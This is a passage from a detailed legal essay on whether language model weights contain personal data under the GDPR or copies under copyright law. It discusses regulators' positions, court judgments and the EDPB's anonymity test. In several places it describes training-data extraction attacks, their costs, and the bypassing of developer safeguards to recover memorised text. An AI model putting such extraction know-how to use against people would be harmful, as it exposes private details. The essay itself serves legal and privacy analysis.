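Some critics have compared embeddings with encrypted text, which is unreadable but still contains the message. The Hamburg DPA rejects the comparison in a footnote. It explains that encryption is a bijective mapping, in which each plaintext corresponds to exactly one ciphertext and vice versa, and anyone with the key can recover the full plaintext. A language model, it argues, has no key that "completely and comprehensively" restores its training data.

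That last statement is true, as the capacity estimates of Morris and colleagues confirm. But it rebuts only the claim that a model contains everything it was trained on, and critics do not need that claim. A data subject is concerned with whether the model contains one address or date of birth, and a file can contain that after losing almost everything else. If a company shreds 999 of its 1,000 personnel files, the remaining file is still personal data.

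A JPEG of someone's face is plainly personal data, even though it also fails Hamburg's test because no key can restore the exact original. Nolte and colleagues' comparison of training to a ZIP file is less apt, because a ZIP file restores its contents perfectly.

They also endorse the suggestion that data in a model resembles pseudonymised data, which the GDPR treats as personal because someone with additional information can attribute it to a person. The resemblance is only partial, because anyone can read the diagnosis in a pseudonymised medical record and only the patient's name is missing. A model's user often has to supply the name to try to get the rest.

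A prompt is partly like a decryption key, since the right opening words can make a model produce the passage that followed them in its training data. But a prompt is less reliable than a key. It works for only some passages, may take many attempts, and can produce a plausible invention that looks exactly like memorized text, whereas the correct key recovers the message the sender wrote.

### Effort and lawful means

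The fallback argument relies on a 2016 judgment about IP addresses. To decide whether someone is identifiable, the Court considered only lawful means that did not require disproportionate time, cost and labour. The Hamburg paper illustrates the idea with a library card, whose number is personal data for someone who can look up the reader in the library's database.

According to the paper, models fail this test for several reasons. Researchers have observed reproduction of training data in models fine-tuned for specific tasks, and typically only under targeted attacks that ordinary users lack the skill and time to carry out. An attacker also needs the original training data to distinguish a memorised fact from a coincidence or an invention, and developers rarely publish it. Deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might also be an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code,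 which covers unauthorised access to protected data.

The claim about fine-tuning was already out of date in July 2024. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI*, a submission to the federal authority dated August 2025, Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, writes that researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all relevant pre-trained models. Pesch cites, among other work, a 2021 study that extracted text from GPT-2, which had no task-specific fine-tuning. The Hamburg paper itself cites this study on another point.

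Pesch also argues that extracting training data does not require an attack, because chatbot users can do it with prompts as simple as "Who is…". The privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines, who answered the same consultation, adds that this is partly by design, since some legitimate uses require models to give out information about people. He sees no way for a developer to define which answers contain personal data or which questions about people are appropriate.

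These prompts work best for people with many web pages about them. A name in the output may also come from the user's own prompt, as in the Swiss law firm VISCHER's (2024) example of a love letter to "Amelia Smith from Manchester". Still, the paper's claim was about models in general, so a single counterexample involving a well-documented politician is enough to refute it.

Researchers need the training data to prove memorisation, but someone who wants a phone number can check the model's answer by dialling it. If the model's answers are so unreliable that the user has to check each one in a public directory, however, the user is identifying people through the directory and the model contributes little. Nolte and colleagues reply that information need not be accurate to be personal data. This is correct, but it supports their argument less than it seems to, because a false statement about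 a real person may have no counterpart in the weights even though, as Hamburg agrees, it is personal data in the output.

The two sides also interpret the cost of extracting training data differently. In 2023 researchers obtained 10,000 examples of training data from ChatGPT for $200, a result cited in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, Bloomberg Tax's report on the Hamburg paper. The Hamburg DPA had already noted that the $200 covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise and time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

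Costs have fallen since then, at least for famous texts. Ahmed and colleagues spent only $2.44 to extract most of a *Harry Potter* novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence is much weaker for private contact details. Subramani and colleagues used prompts taken from the training data, which an outsider would rarely have, and Luo and colleagues attribute most successful extractions of such details to guessing. Hamburg's claim of disproportionate effort may well be right for a person whose details appeared once on an obscure page.

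On the fallback argument, Pesch and the Hamburg paper apply roughly the same legal standard but disagree about the facts. Pesch's submission accepts that a model can count as anonymous even if some personal data is extractable, provided that identification is not reasonably likely. It also accepts that a company using a pre-trained model for a narrow task will not usually increase the risk by much. But for publicly available general-purpose models, Pesch considers it highly likely or even certain that at least some people will be identified, because researchers keep trying and succeeding.

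The criminal-law point is narrow. The paper says only that an offence "cannot be ruled out", and only where someone deliberately defeats a technical safeguard. Asking a chatbot an ordinary question does not defeat a safeguard, and neither does running an open-weight model without the developer's filters.

### The Danish comparison with a statistical report

Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in October 2023, in guidance for public bodies. The authority said that, as a clear starting point, an AI model is not personal data but only the result of processing personal data. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures.

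The authority applied this view in January 2024, in an opinion that Kammeradvokaten quotes at length. A group of Danish municipalities had developed language models to help staff answer requests for official documents. The models searched case files for names, identity numbers and other details that staff might need to remove. The training data came from municipal websites and included names, job titles and phone numbers. One of the municipalities, Sønderborg, wanted to publish the basic model.

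The authority found that data protection law did not, as a starting point, cover publication of the model. It reasoned that an AI system, unlike a database, contains only the logic of the patterns it has learned to recognise, which it then looks for in new data. This reasoning works fairly well for a tool that spots names in a document, but less well for a chatbot, which can write out a name and the details that go with it without being given a document.

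Nolte and colleagues make the related objection that nobody can query a statistical report with a person's name and get that person's details back. The comparison is also weak because a report is free of personal data only if its figures really are aggregated. Statistical offices routinely suppress table cells that cover only one or two people, and a memorised email address is like a cell that covers one person.

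The Danish authority also recognises in its guidance that attackers can sometimes re-identify people from a model, and that a successful attack may be a personal data breach. It maintains that this risk does not make the model personal data. Yet the GDPR defines such a breach as one that affects personal data that is transmitted, stored or otherwise processed. If an attack on the model alone can cause a breach, it is hard to see what personal data was involved unless the model held it.

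The Danish state's lawyers, Kammeradvokaten, have since advised against relying on this position. They wrote a memo in October 2025 for government bodies that wanted to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on OpenAI's models. After reviewing the Danish and Hamburg views, they concluded that courts would most likely find that Copilot's models, including GPT-4.5, contain personal data. By then the EDPB had also rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous.

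### Hamburg's reported change of view

The Hamburg authority may no longer hold the view in its paper. On 22 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard a consumer organisation's urgent application to stop Meta from training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and rejected it the next day. The court also heard from the Hamburg commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, whose office supervises Meta locally. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that during the hearing Fuchs abandoned the opinion that language models are not personal data.

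Pesch did not attend the hearing and relies on two people who did, one involved on the consumer organisation's side and the other an independent observer. Pesch reports that their accounts agreed. The official minutes of the six-hour hearing are three pages long and record only that the authority made a statement. Pesch repeated the report in the August 2025 submission, again citing two sources, so the submission is not separate confirmation. Pesch had argued since 2023 that such models are personal data, and so had an interest in Hamburg adopting that view, but this is no reason to doubt that the two witnesses said what Pesch reports.

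Another account of the hearing, Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), reports that the authority criticized Meta on other grounds. The authority argued, for example, that posts visible only after logging in are not public, and that users could not have foreseen AI training when they wrote older posts.

The authority's own words are less clear. Five days after the hearing, the Hamburg DPA updated *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a web page that explains to Facebook and Instagram users how to object to the training. The page warns that training data is "irrevocably incorporated into artificial intelligence models" and that current technology cannot remove its influence. It does not mention the 2024 paper, and it sounds quite different from that paper's claim that training dissolves every reference to a person. The two positions could both be true, since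 data could permanently influence the weights without the weights still containing information about anyone.

According to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court*, Fuchs later told a reporter that his office still thought Meta's training should stop and that he expected the EU's highest court to decide the matter. His objection was to training, which the paper's third thesis had always required to comply with the GDPR, so he could oppose Meta's plans without changing his mind about what a finished model contains. The paper was still on the authority's website when Kammeradvokaten's lawyers accessed it on 1 October 2025, and their memo presents it as Hamburg's view.

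## The European Data Protection Board's test for an anonymous model

Five months after Hamburg published its paper, the EDPB rejected the view that a finished model never contains personal data. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a developer can still show that a particular model is anonymous, but national authorities should start by assuming that this will take a thorough evaluation. These authorities should take "utmost account" of the opinion, though the EU Court of Justice ultimately decides what the GDPR means.

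The EDPB rules out anonymity for models built to give out information about people in their training data. Its examples are a voice generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. The second example could cover general chatbots, because their developers want them to answer questions about politicians and scientists correctly. Desfontaines told the German federal authority that giving out such information is partly what these models are for. The EDPB does not say whether that makes a chatbot "designed" to provide personal data. If it does, most chatbots are not anonymous, and the rest of the test is irrelevant to them.

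For all other models, the EDPB assumes the parameters may have "absorbed" personal data, so it does not accept Hamburg's main argument. Its test is whether someone can get the information back out.

### The two conditions

A model is anonymous only if both of the following are insignificantly likely for any data subject, given all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use:

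- someone extracts personal data about a person in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Direct extraction includes inferring personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of the query interface. Someone who has the model file can read token probabilities, train the model further or inspect its internal activity, which a customer typing questions into a website normally can't do.

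The EDPB does not say how low a likelihood must be to count as "insignificant", and the thresholds from research on books do not transfer well to personal data. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model would produce it about once in a thousand tries, which they could measure because they already had the book. Someone looking for a stranger's phone number doesn't know the right answer. If a model gives the correct number once in a thousand tries and 999 other numbers, that person can't tell from the output which one is correct.

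The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted for consultation in July 2026, deals with a similar case. Someone uses a dataset about a large organisation to infer employees' salaries and gets one right, but can only guess which one. The EDPB says this technique is not effective enough to make the data personal. By the same reasoning, a model that produces a few real phone numbers among many invented ones might pass, unless the numbers are easy to check. Anyone can check a phone number by dialling it, but a diagnosis is much harder to verify.

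The words "for any data subject" make the test strict in another way. Suppose a training set mentions 50 million people and the model reliably outputs private details about 50 of them. The risk for a person picked at random is one in a million, but for those 50 it is close to 100%. This model fails the test because, under the draft guidelines, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every individual in it, and a technique can succeed even if it works against just one person.

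The opinion also contains a looser formulation, under which authorities should check that "any output" from a query does not relate to people whose data the developer used for training. This would be impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because a user can ask any chatbot for a poem about a named neighbour, and the poem will relate to the neighbour whatever the weights contain. The two conditions above are more sensible because they cover only personal data obtained from the model, so a model's legal status does not depend on what its users type.

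### What a developer has to show

The EDPB lists five objective factors for deciding which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use:

- the characteristics of the training data, the model and the training procedure, such as how unusual or precise the records are;
- the context in which the developer releases or uses the model;
- the additional information that would allow identification and that a given person might have;
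- the cost and time needed to get that information;
- the technology available now, and how it is developing.

Developers can support a claim that their model is anonymous by showing that they chose sources containing little personal data, filtered out what they did not need, and used training methods that make it harder to identify individuals. They can also submit audits, code reviews and the results of attacks on their own model. The EDPB names attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction as attacks to test against. It adds that a successful defence against a known attack is evidence only about that attack. None of the kinds of evidence the EDPB lists is conclusive, and a developer may use other methods that protect people equally well.

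Authorities should ideally look for several documents, including an analysis of the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that an average item leaves little trace once the training set is large enough for the model's capacity. But the ratio can only support a claim of anonymity, not establish it, because the test covers any data subject and an average is a poor guide to people whose details appear hundreds of times.

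If the documents do not convince the authority that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, the authority may conclude, without extracting anyone's data, that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability principle. In practice, developers therefore have to provide evidence that their models are anonymous. This is a heavy burden, but an outsider would find it much harder to prove the opposite, because only developers have the training data and the weights.

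### The same weights inside a firm and in public

Suppose an insurer trains a model on old claims files and lets forty employees use it. An authority deciding whether the model is anonymous would consider what those employees could find out from it and who else might obtain it. If the insurer then publishes the weights, the EDPB says the authority's conclusion might differ, because an unknown number of people can now try an unknown range of methods on the model. The same weights might therefore be anonymous inside the firm but not after publication.

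Under the GDPR, whether a file contains personal data depends on whether someone can identify a person from it. That depends partly on who has the file and what else they know, so containing personal data is not simply a physical property of the file. For example, a hospital that holds the key to a list of patient codes can read it as a list of names, but a stranger who finds the list on a train may be unable to.

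An internal model does not automatically count as anonymous. In one example from the draft guidelines, a research institute keeps a table of medical data under strong security. The institute still has to consider staff with access, people who receive the table by mistake, hackers, public authorities that might demand it, and anyone who later gets the data from any of these. Elsewhere the EDPB adds rogue employees, unethical companies and foreign intelligence agencies to the possible intruders, though not all will matter in every case.

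Publication is also hard to reverse. If researchers later find a better extraction method, the insurer can restrict access to its internal model or delete it, but it can't recall copies of a published model that other people have downloaded. The EDPB notes that re-identification tends to get easier over time. Anonymous data becomes personal again if the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant.

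A licence that forbids users to extract personal data does only a little to show that a model is anonymous. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. It accepts such terms only as a supplement to technical measures. It does assume that people will generally obey the law itself, but evidence of weak enforcement or past breaches can rebut that assumption.

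### Why output filters are not enough

An output filter can stop a chatbot from giving out an email address without changing what someone could recover from the weights. The EDPB recognises that output measures may make a query less likely to return personal data but have no effect on direct extraction. Its test requires both risks to be insignificant, so good filters alone do not make a model anonymous.

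Liu and colleagues recovered books after bypassing developers' protections, so the weights must have contained those books even while the protections were in place. A filter on phone numbers also leaves the weights unchanged.

Filters matter more if nobody outside the company can reach the weights, and they offer no benefit once someone publishes the weights. A company that offers its model only through a website can combine filters with strict access controls. An authority then has to judge how likely an insider or a thief is to obtain the weights.

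### Whose means count

The GDPR's recital on identifiability refers to the means that "the controller or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Lawyers have long disagreed about who counts as another person. On an absolute reading, information is personal data for everyone if anybody could link it to a person. On a relative reading, it is personal data only for those who have access to it and could realistically make the link themselves or with someone's help.

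The Court of Justice took a largely relative view in *Breyer*, the 2016 judgment on IP addresses that Hamburg also relies on. German federal websites had recorded visitors' IP addresses, and only the visitors' internet providers knew whose addresses they were. The Court considered that someone else's knowledge counts if the holder of the data has a realistic way to use it. The addresses were therefore personal data for the website operator if it had legal channels for obtaining the identifying information.

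The Court returned to the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders affected by the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, the SRB passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form without mentioning this in its privacy statement. The Court accepted that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

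The agency lost on its privacy statement. It argued that it had not needed to tell people about Deloitte if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. The Court held that the duty to inform arises when the data is collected, so the question was whether the agency itself could identify the commenters, and it could. The same information can therefore be anonymous for one organisation while another still owes duties to the people it concerns.

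The judgment came nine months after the opinion on AI models. The EDPB's 2026 draft cites the judgment repeatedly and accepts that information may be anonymous for some entities and personal for others, but it adds two qualifications that matter for model weights. First, if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass information on, and nobody can rule out that the recipient has reasonable means to identify someone, the information is personal for both of them for that transfer. Second, a company that processes data on another organisation's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from that organisation's perspective. A cloud provider that runs a customer's model therefore could not argue that the weights are anonymous because the provider itself cannot identify anyone from them.

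The rule on processing for others is open to challenge. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* calls it striking because the Banco Popular case was about sharing data with such a processor, although the Court could not take that into account. According to the EDPB, the consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. The final text may differ.

### A model as personal data only for some users

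David Rosenthal, a Swiss lawyer, applied the relative reading to language models in VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). Unlike Hamburg, he accepts that a model retains some facts about people who appear often in its training data. Nobody can read those facts in the model file, and they come out only in answer to a suitable prompt, so Rosenthal treats the prompt as the means of identification. Whether a model contains personal data therefore depends on the user. It does only if that user is reasonably likely to write a prompt that brings the data out, and if those who see the answer can tell whom it is about.

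Rosenthal also considers the user's interest in identifying someone. Swiss case law asks both whether identification is possible with a certain effort and whether anyone has enough reason to make that effort. Rosenthal thinks EU law leads to much the same result, because people would not reasonably go to trouble for information they don't want. He compares the situation to a large, disorganised pile of documents that contains an identifying detail. The owner will search the pile only if the detail is worth the effort.

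The comparison with a pile of paper fails for quick lookups, where models are most useful. A person needs days to search the pile but can ask a model about a named individual in seconds and at almost no cost, so even a slight interest is reason enough to ask. The comparison works better for facts that come out only after thousands of attempts or with a carefully built prompt.

Rosenthal acknowledges that the Court, in its judgment on vehicle identification numbers, asked whether a party reasonably has the means to identify someone, not whether it uses them. He expects the difference to be small in practice. The EDPB is more sceptical of interest as a factor. It cautions authorities against relying on "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. It allows authorities to consider the value of the information,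 but only to decide whether that value offsets the cost and effort of getting the information.

Rosenthal also cites the "motivated intruder" test of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, which considers whether someone with average skills and no prior knowledge could identify people by legal means. He reads it as support for considering whether anyone would want the information. This is only partly convincing, since the ICO assumes that the intruder already wants it. That assumption is close to the EDPB's reason for not relying on a lack of motivation.

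Still, Rosenthal identifies a real problem with the broader reading. Many people have AI models on their computers without knowing it. If each of those models counts as personal data for whoever stores it, a company could become responsible for information about strangers that it has never seen and will never look for.

### How both readings work for an open-weight model

If a company publishes an open-weight model that can state a well-known politician's date of birth and a few less-known people's email addresses, it has to treat the model as personal data under both the EDPB's reading and Rosenthal's. The EDPB's reading leads to this result because anyone in the world can download the file and query it without filters. Rosenthal says that someone who passes on information that is anonymous to them still discloses personal data if the recipients can identify people with it. Among thousands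 of downloaders, some will certainly ask about named people.

The readings give different results for a firm that downloads the model and uses it only to sort invoices into categories. On Rosenthal's view, the firm holds no personal data in the weights, because nobody there is likely to ask the model about the politician or the email addresses. The opinion suggests that the firm does hold personal data, because its wording covers means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. An example in the draft guidelines also supports this reading. If the information needed to work out an employee's salary is public, the EDPB says everyone should be presumed to have access to it, so the inference is possible from everyone's perspective.

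After *SRB*, the firm could argue that an authority must look at the firm's own situation. It might remove the general chat interface, restrict who can reach the weights and accept only invoices as input. The EDPB is willing to consider objective facts about access like these, but a statement that employees have no interest in politicians' birthdays carries little weight. I think the best way to reconcile the two readings is to focus on what a user could easily do and give very little weight to what the user wants.

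This would not help a firm that gives its employees an open chat window. Some employees will ask about customers, job applicants or each other, and both Rosenthal and the EDPB would then expect the model to be able to answer with personal data.

### How they work for someone mentioned once

Now suppose that a local news site once reported a plumber's bankruptcy, and that the page was included in the same model's trillions of tokens of training data. The *Hubble* experiments suggest that a single mention usually leaves nothing anyone can recover.

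Rosenthal would say the model contains no personal data about the plumber. The EDPB's test probably leads to the same conclusion for this one person, because the risk is insignificant. A neighbour who remembers the article might ask why the plumber went bankrupt and receive a plausible explanation. But the name and the bankruptcy came from the neighbour's question, and the model could have invented the rest.

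The model as a whole still fails the EDPB's test because of the politician and the email addresses. Under the draft guidelines, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal data when its parts are not treated separately, and the parts of a model are hard to separate. The developer therefore needs a legal basis for holding the weights. But the plumber has little claim, because the right to erasure covers personal data about the person who asks for it, and in this example the weights hold none about the plumber.

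The result changes if a debt collector fine-tunes the model on 5,000 case files, including the plumber's, and trains on each file several times. The plumber is now one of a few thousand people in the fine-tuning data, and the staff have both the plumber's name and a reason to ask for the details. Both readings would treat that model as containing the plumber's data if the staff can extract those details. The number of web pages that mention someone is therefore not enough to decide whether a model contains their data.

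Being in the training data can be sensitive in such cases too. If a model was trained only on a debt collector's cases, knowing that someone's file was used reveals that the person probably had debts, whereas a page's presence in a huge web collection reveals almost nothing because most public pages are in it. The EDPB uses the example of a rowing club, where showing that a person is in the dataset reveals that they are a member.

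### Telling memory from a good guess

The draft guidelines also offer a way to decide whether information about a person comes from that person's data or from general patterns. This matters because a model can produce true statements about people who were not in its training data. The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose past loan data shows that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank can use this pattern to predict whether a new applicant will repay, but the prediction does not turn the old data into data about that applicant.

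Ideally, someone traces how the model reached its answer. If that is impossible, the EDPB suggests comparing two models, A(D), trained on the original dataset D, and A(D′), trained on D′, which is the same dataset without any records about John Smith. If both models infer a fact about Smith equally well, the inference comes from the population at large. If only A(D) can infer it, that model relates to Smith.

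This is a much better test than asking whether weights "store" anything. Its logic is similar to that of Wei and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, who compared details a model had seen in training with details it had not, although they compared different people in one model rather than one person across two models.

The difficulty is cost. Nobody will train a large commercial model a second time for every person who complains. Developers can run the comparison on smaller models, though small models memorise less, or make changes to training whose effect they can calculate in advance. Differential privacy, one of the methods the EDPB recommends, does the latter. It adds random noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the result. In its basic form, it guarantees that for every set of possible outcomes R,

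Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R]

where D and D′ differ by one record and ε is a number the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1, adding the record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, which on its own promises very little. The protection also weakens if someone appears in several records, because the limit for k records is e^(kε). A developer who tells an authority that it used differential privacy should therefore also say what ε was and whether it counted pages or people.

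If the original data is gone and nobody can make the comparison, the EDPB lets the holder show instead that the inference could have come from general knowledge. This is easy to show for an email address of the form firstname.lastname at a known company, but hard for an unlisted phone number.

### Other authorities and the Meta judgments

Other European regulators have mostly moved toward the EDPB's position. The UK's ICO, which is outside the EDPB, said in December 2024 that generative models may embed training data in a form people can retrieve, and treated the claim that models store no personal data as a misconception. Germany's federal authority consulted on the question in 2025, and its officials Bortnikov and Gosten have since taken a similar view.

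France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advised developers in July 2025 to analyse and document whether their models fall under the GDPR. It also suggested building a model into a system with robust filters, so that using the system does not have to involve personal data from the model. This is compatible with the EDPB's opinion if users can access only the system, not the model itself, so it would not work for an open-weight model.

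Two German courts have considered urgent applications over Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. In May 2025 the Cologne court, in the case in which the Hamburg commissioner spoke, found after a summary examination that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest for the training. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from the Dutch foundation SOMI because the matter was not urgent enough. Both cases concerned whether Meta could use the posts, so they are weak authority on what a finished model contains. A court can consider the training lawful and still regard the weights as personal data, in which case the company also needs a legal basis for keeping them.

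### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a relative reading into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the draft, as quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an entity that "cannot identify the natural person to whom the information relates", given the means that entity is reasonably likely to use. Another entity's ability to identify the person would not be enough to make the information personal for the first.

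This change would have helped companies that hold coded data without the key. It would probably have done less for companies that run language models, since they can usually type in a name and see what comes out. It would have mattered more to a business that stores weights for others and cannot run them. It would also have strengthened Rosenthal's position, because it focuses on the means each entity is likely to use, but it would not have settled whether a lack of interest counts.

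The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the proposal in a joint opinion. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Member states had resisted the change since February 2026. On 21 October 2026 they agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

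The proposal could still be adopted, because the Council has to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, although Germany's reported objections were to cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

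The Council also wants to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, with a right for people to object. If that becomes law, developers will find it easier to justify the training, but they will still have to show that the resulting weights are anonymous if they want to treat them as outside the GDPR.

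## When a memorised work counts as a copy inside the model

A copyright court asks only whether a model contains copies of the works a claimant names. This is narrower than the EDPB's test, which requires an authority to consider everyone in the training data. In November 2025, an English court and a German court gave opposite answers to the copyright question within a week of each other. The German court gave the same answer in July 2026, this time about music.

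### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) in its judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on these lyrics.

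GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for each song's lyrics by title, and sometimes for the chorus or a particular verse. It answered with altered versions of the original lyrics. It did not search the web, so the words could not have come from a page it had just fetched.

OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical correlations and do not store specific training data. The court rejected this in four steps:

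1. The lyrics came from the model. The prompts were simple and did not contain them, and the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, as PwC's *LG München* reports.
2. The lyrics are fixed in a physical object. Nobody has to point to a separate block of data, because it is enough that the parameters into which training broke them down are in the model.
3. People can perceive the lyrics indirectly, by prompting the model.
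4. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so it makes no difference that the model holds probabilities and not text.

For some of the tests, GEMA's lawyers set up a custom version of the chatbot and told it that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. This instruction may have made the model more likely to answer, but it did not supply any of the lyrics, so it does not weaken the first step. The instruction matters more to the question of who is responsible for the output. The court held that the operator is responsible unless the user provokes the output, and that simple prompts do not provoke it.

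GEMA lost only its claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Both sides had suggested asking the EU Court of Justice to interpret the underlying EU law, but the Munich court decided the case itself. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### Six melodies in Suno's music generator

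GEMA's case against Suno, which the same chamber decided on 31 July 2026, was harder to prove because it concerned melodies. Suno is an American company whose generator turns a text prompt into a song. GEMA's claim covered only the music, not the lyrics, of six works, including "Daddy Cool", "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". According to Conventus Law's summary, Suno had trained its models on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including these six works, and kept the finished model on servers in Germany.

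GEMA entered each song's lyrics, title and a style tag into Suno, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and some of the resulting tracks had the original tune. Suno replied that GEMA had provoked this by typing in the full lyrics.

The court did not accept that. It reasoned that lyrics determine where the stressed beats should fall, but a composer can set the same words to entirely different music, so if the output had the original melody, the melody must have come from the model. It also reasoned that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the input, the parameters and therefore the probabilities stay the same. The court therefore considered one matching output per work sufficient and saw no need for an expert opinion.

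However, repeated attempts make a coincidental match more likely. If a new tune had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resembling the original closely enough, 176 attempts would produce at least one match about 16% of the time. The chance per attempt must be far lower for a whole song. In the track based on "Atemlos durch die Nacht", for example, the court found both the melody and the way the composition builds. Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for a short refrain. GEMA could have addressed this objection by running the same test on songs released after Suno's training, much as researchers have tested language models on new books.

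The court also relaxed its definition of memorisation. In the OpenAI case, it had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". In *Suno*, it required only that the parameters had absorbed part of a work's content, as opposed to the patterns a model normally learns. It did not require an exact copy, because audio models discard fine detail by design.

This is looser than Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion. It suits music because copyright in a composition covers the melody separately from any recording, and a cover version still reproduces the melody. But it makes memorisation harder to distinguish from generalisation. Many disco songs share a bass pattern and chord sequence, so a court has to decide when a resemblance goes beyond what is common to the genre.

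The first of Suno's two technical defences was that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored these six works, and that research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training set. Suno itself had described that mechanism for popular songs.

Suno also argued that a copy requires a stable, addressable place in storage where someone can retrieve the work repeatedly, regardless of context. The court considered this condition met for anyone with full access to the parameters, and added that the reproduction right does not require repeatable playback. It compared the model to a progressive JPEG, an image format that scatters the picture's information, and to an MP3, which keeps only what people can hear.

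Those comparisons are a good answer to the objections that the songs are scattered and incomplete, but a weaker one on reliability, because an MP3 plays the same song every time and Suno's generator sometimes needed 176 attempts. On reliability, the court's argument depends on its reading of the law.

The court rejected one of GEMA's arguments because the model reproduced the works unreliably. German law gives authors a specific right over making works available so that people can access them at a time of their choosing, and the court held that a user who may need 176 attempts does not have such access. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public. The court said that by offering the model, Suno held the memorised works ready for retrieval, whether or not anyone retrieved them.

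Suno could appeal, and Conventus Law expected it to. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* notes that the court had not yet set the amount of damages.

### Why the text and data mining exception did not apply

EU copyright law lets people copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. It defines this mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Rightsholders can opt out unless the mining is for scientific research by certain institutions. The Munich court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, such as format conversions and backups.

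The court refused to extend the mining exception to copies inside the model. Mining evaluates information about works, and the legislature assumed that this does not affect the author's commercial interests. Memorising a song goes beyond analysis because the model copies the song itself. The court also declined to apply the exception by analogy. Authors receive no payment under the exception, and the court placed the risk of memorisation entirely on the developer.

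In *Suno* the court added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover any training on protected works. Taken literally, this would exclude most large generative models. In the OpenAI judgment, the same court noted that researchers have no complete solution for preventing a model from generating training data. The rule also goes further than it needs to. Most works leave nothing in a model that anyone can recover, and authors whose works do remain could sue over those copies while the exception continued to cover the other works.

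Suno would have lost the exception in any case. The court found that Suno lacked lawful access because it had circumvented the Rolling Cipher, which YouTube uses to stop people from downloading what they can listen to.

The court also applied American law to Suno's training in the United States. It rejected fair use, partly because the songs reappeared in the output, but left open whether the weights are copies under that law.

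### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

On 4 November 2025, a week before the judgment on lyrics, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The picture agency Getty had claimed that Stability infringed its copyright by training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs. It dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim over the generated images after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

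That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy" made abroad. Under the UK statute, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model met this definition because making it in the UK would have involved copying Getty's photographs.

The judge agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a model that people download could in principle be one. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it contains the work or once did. Training on Getty's photographs had altered the model's weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs, so the claim failed.

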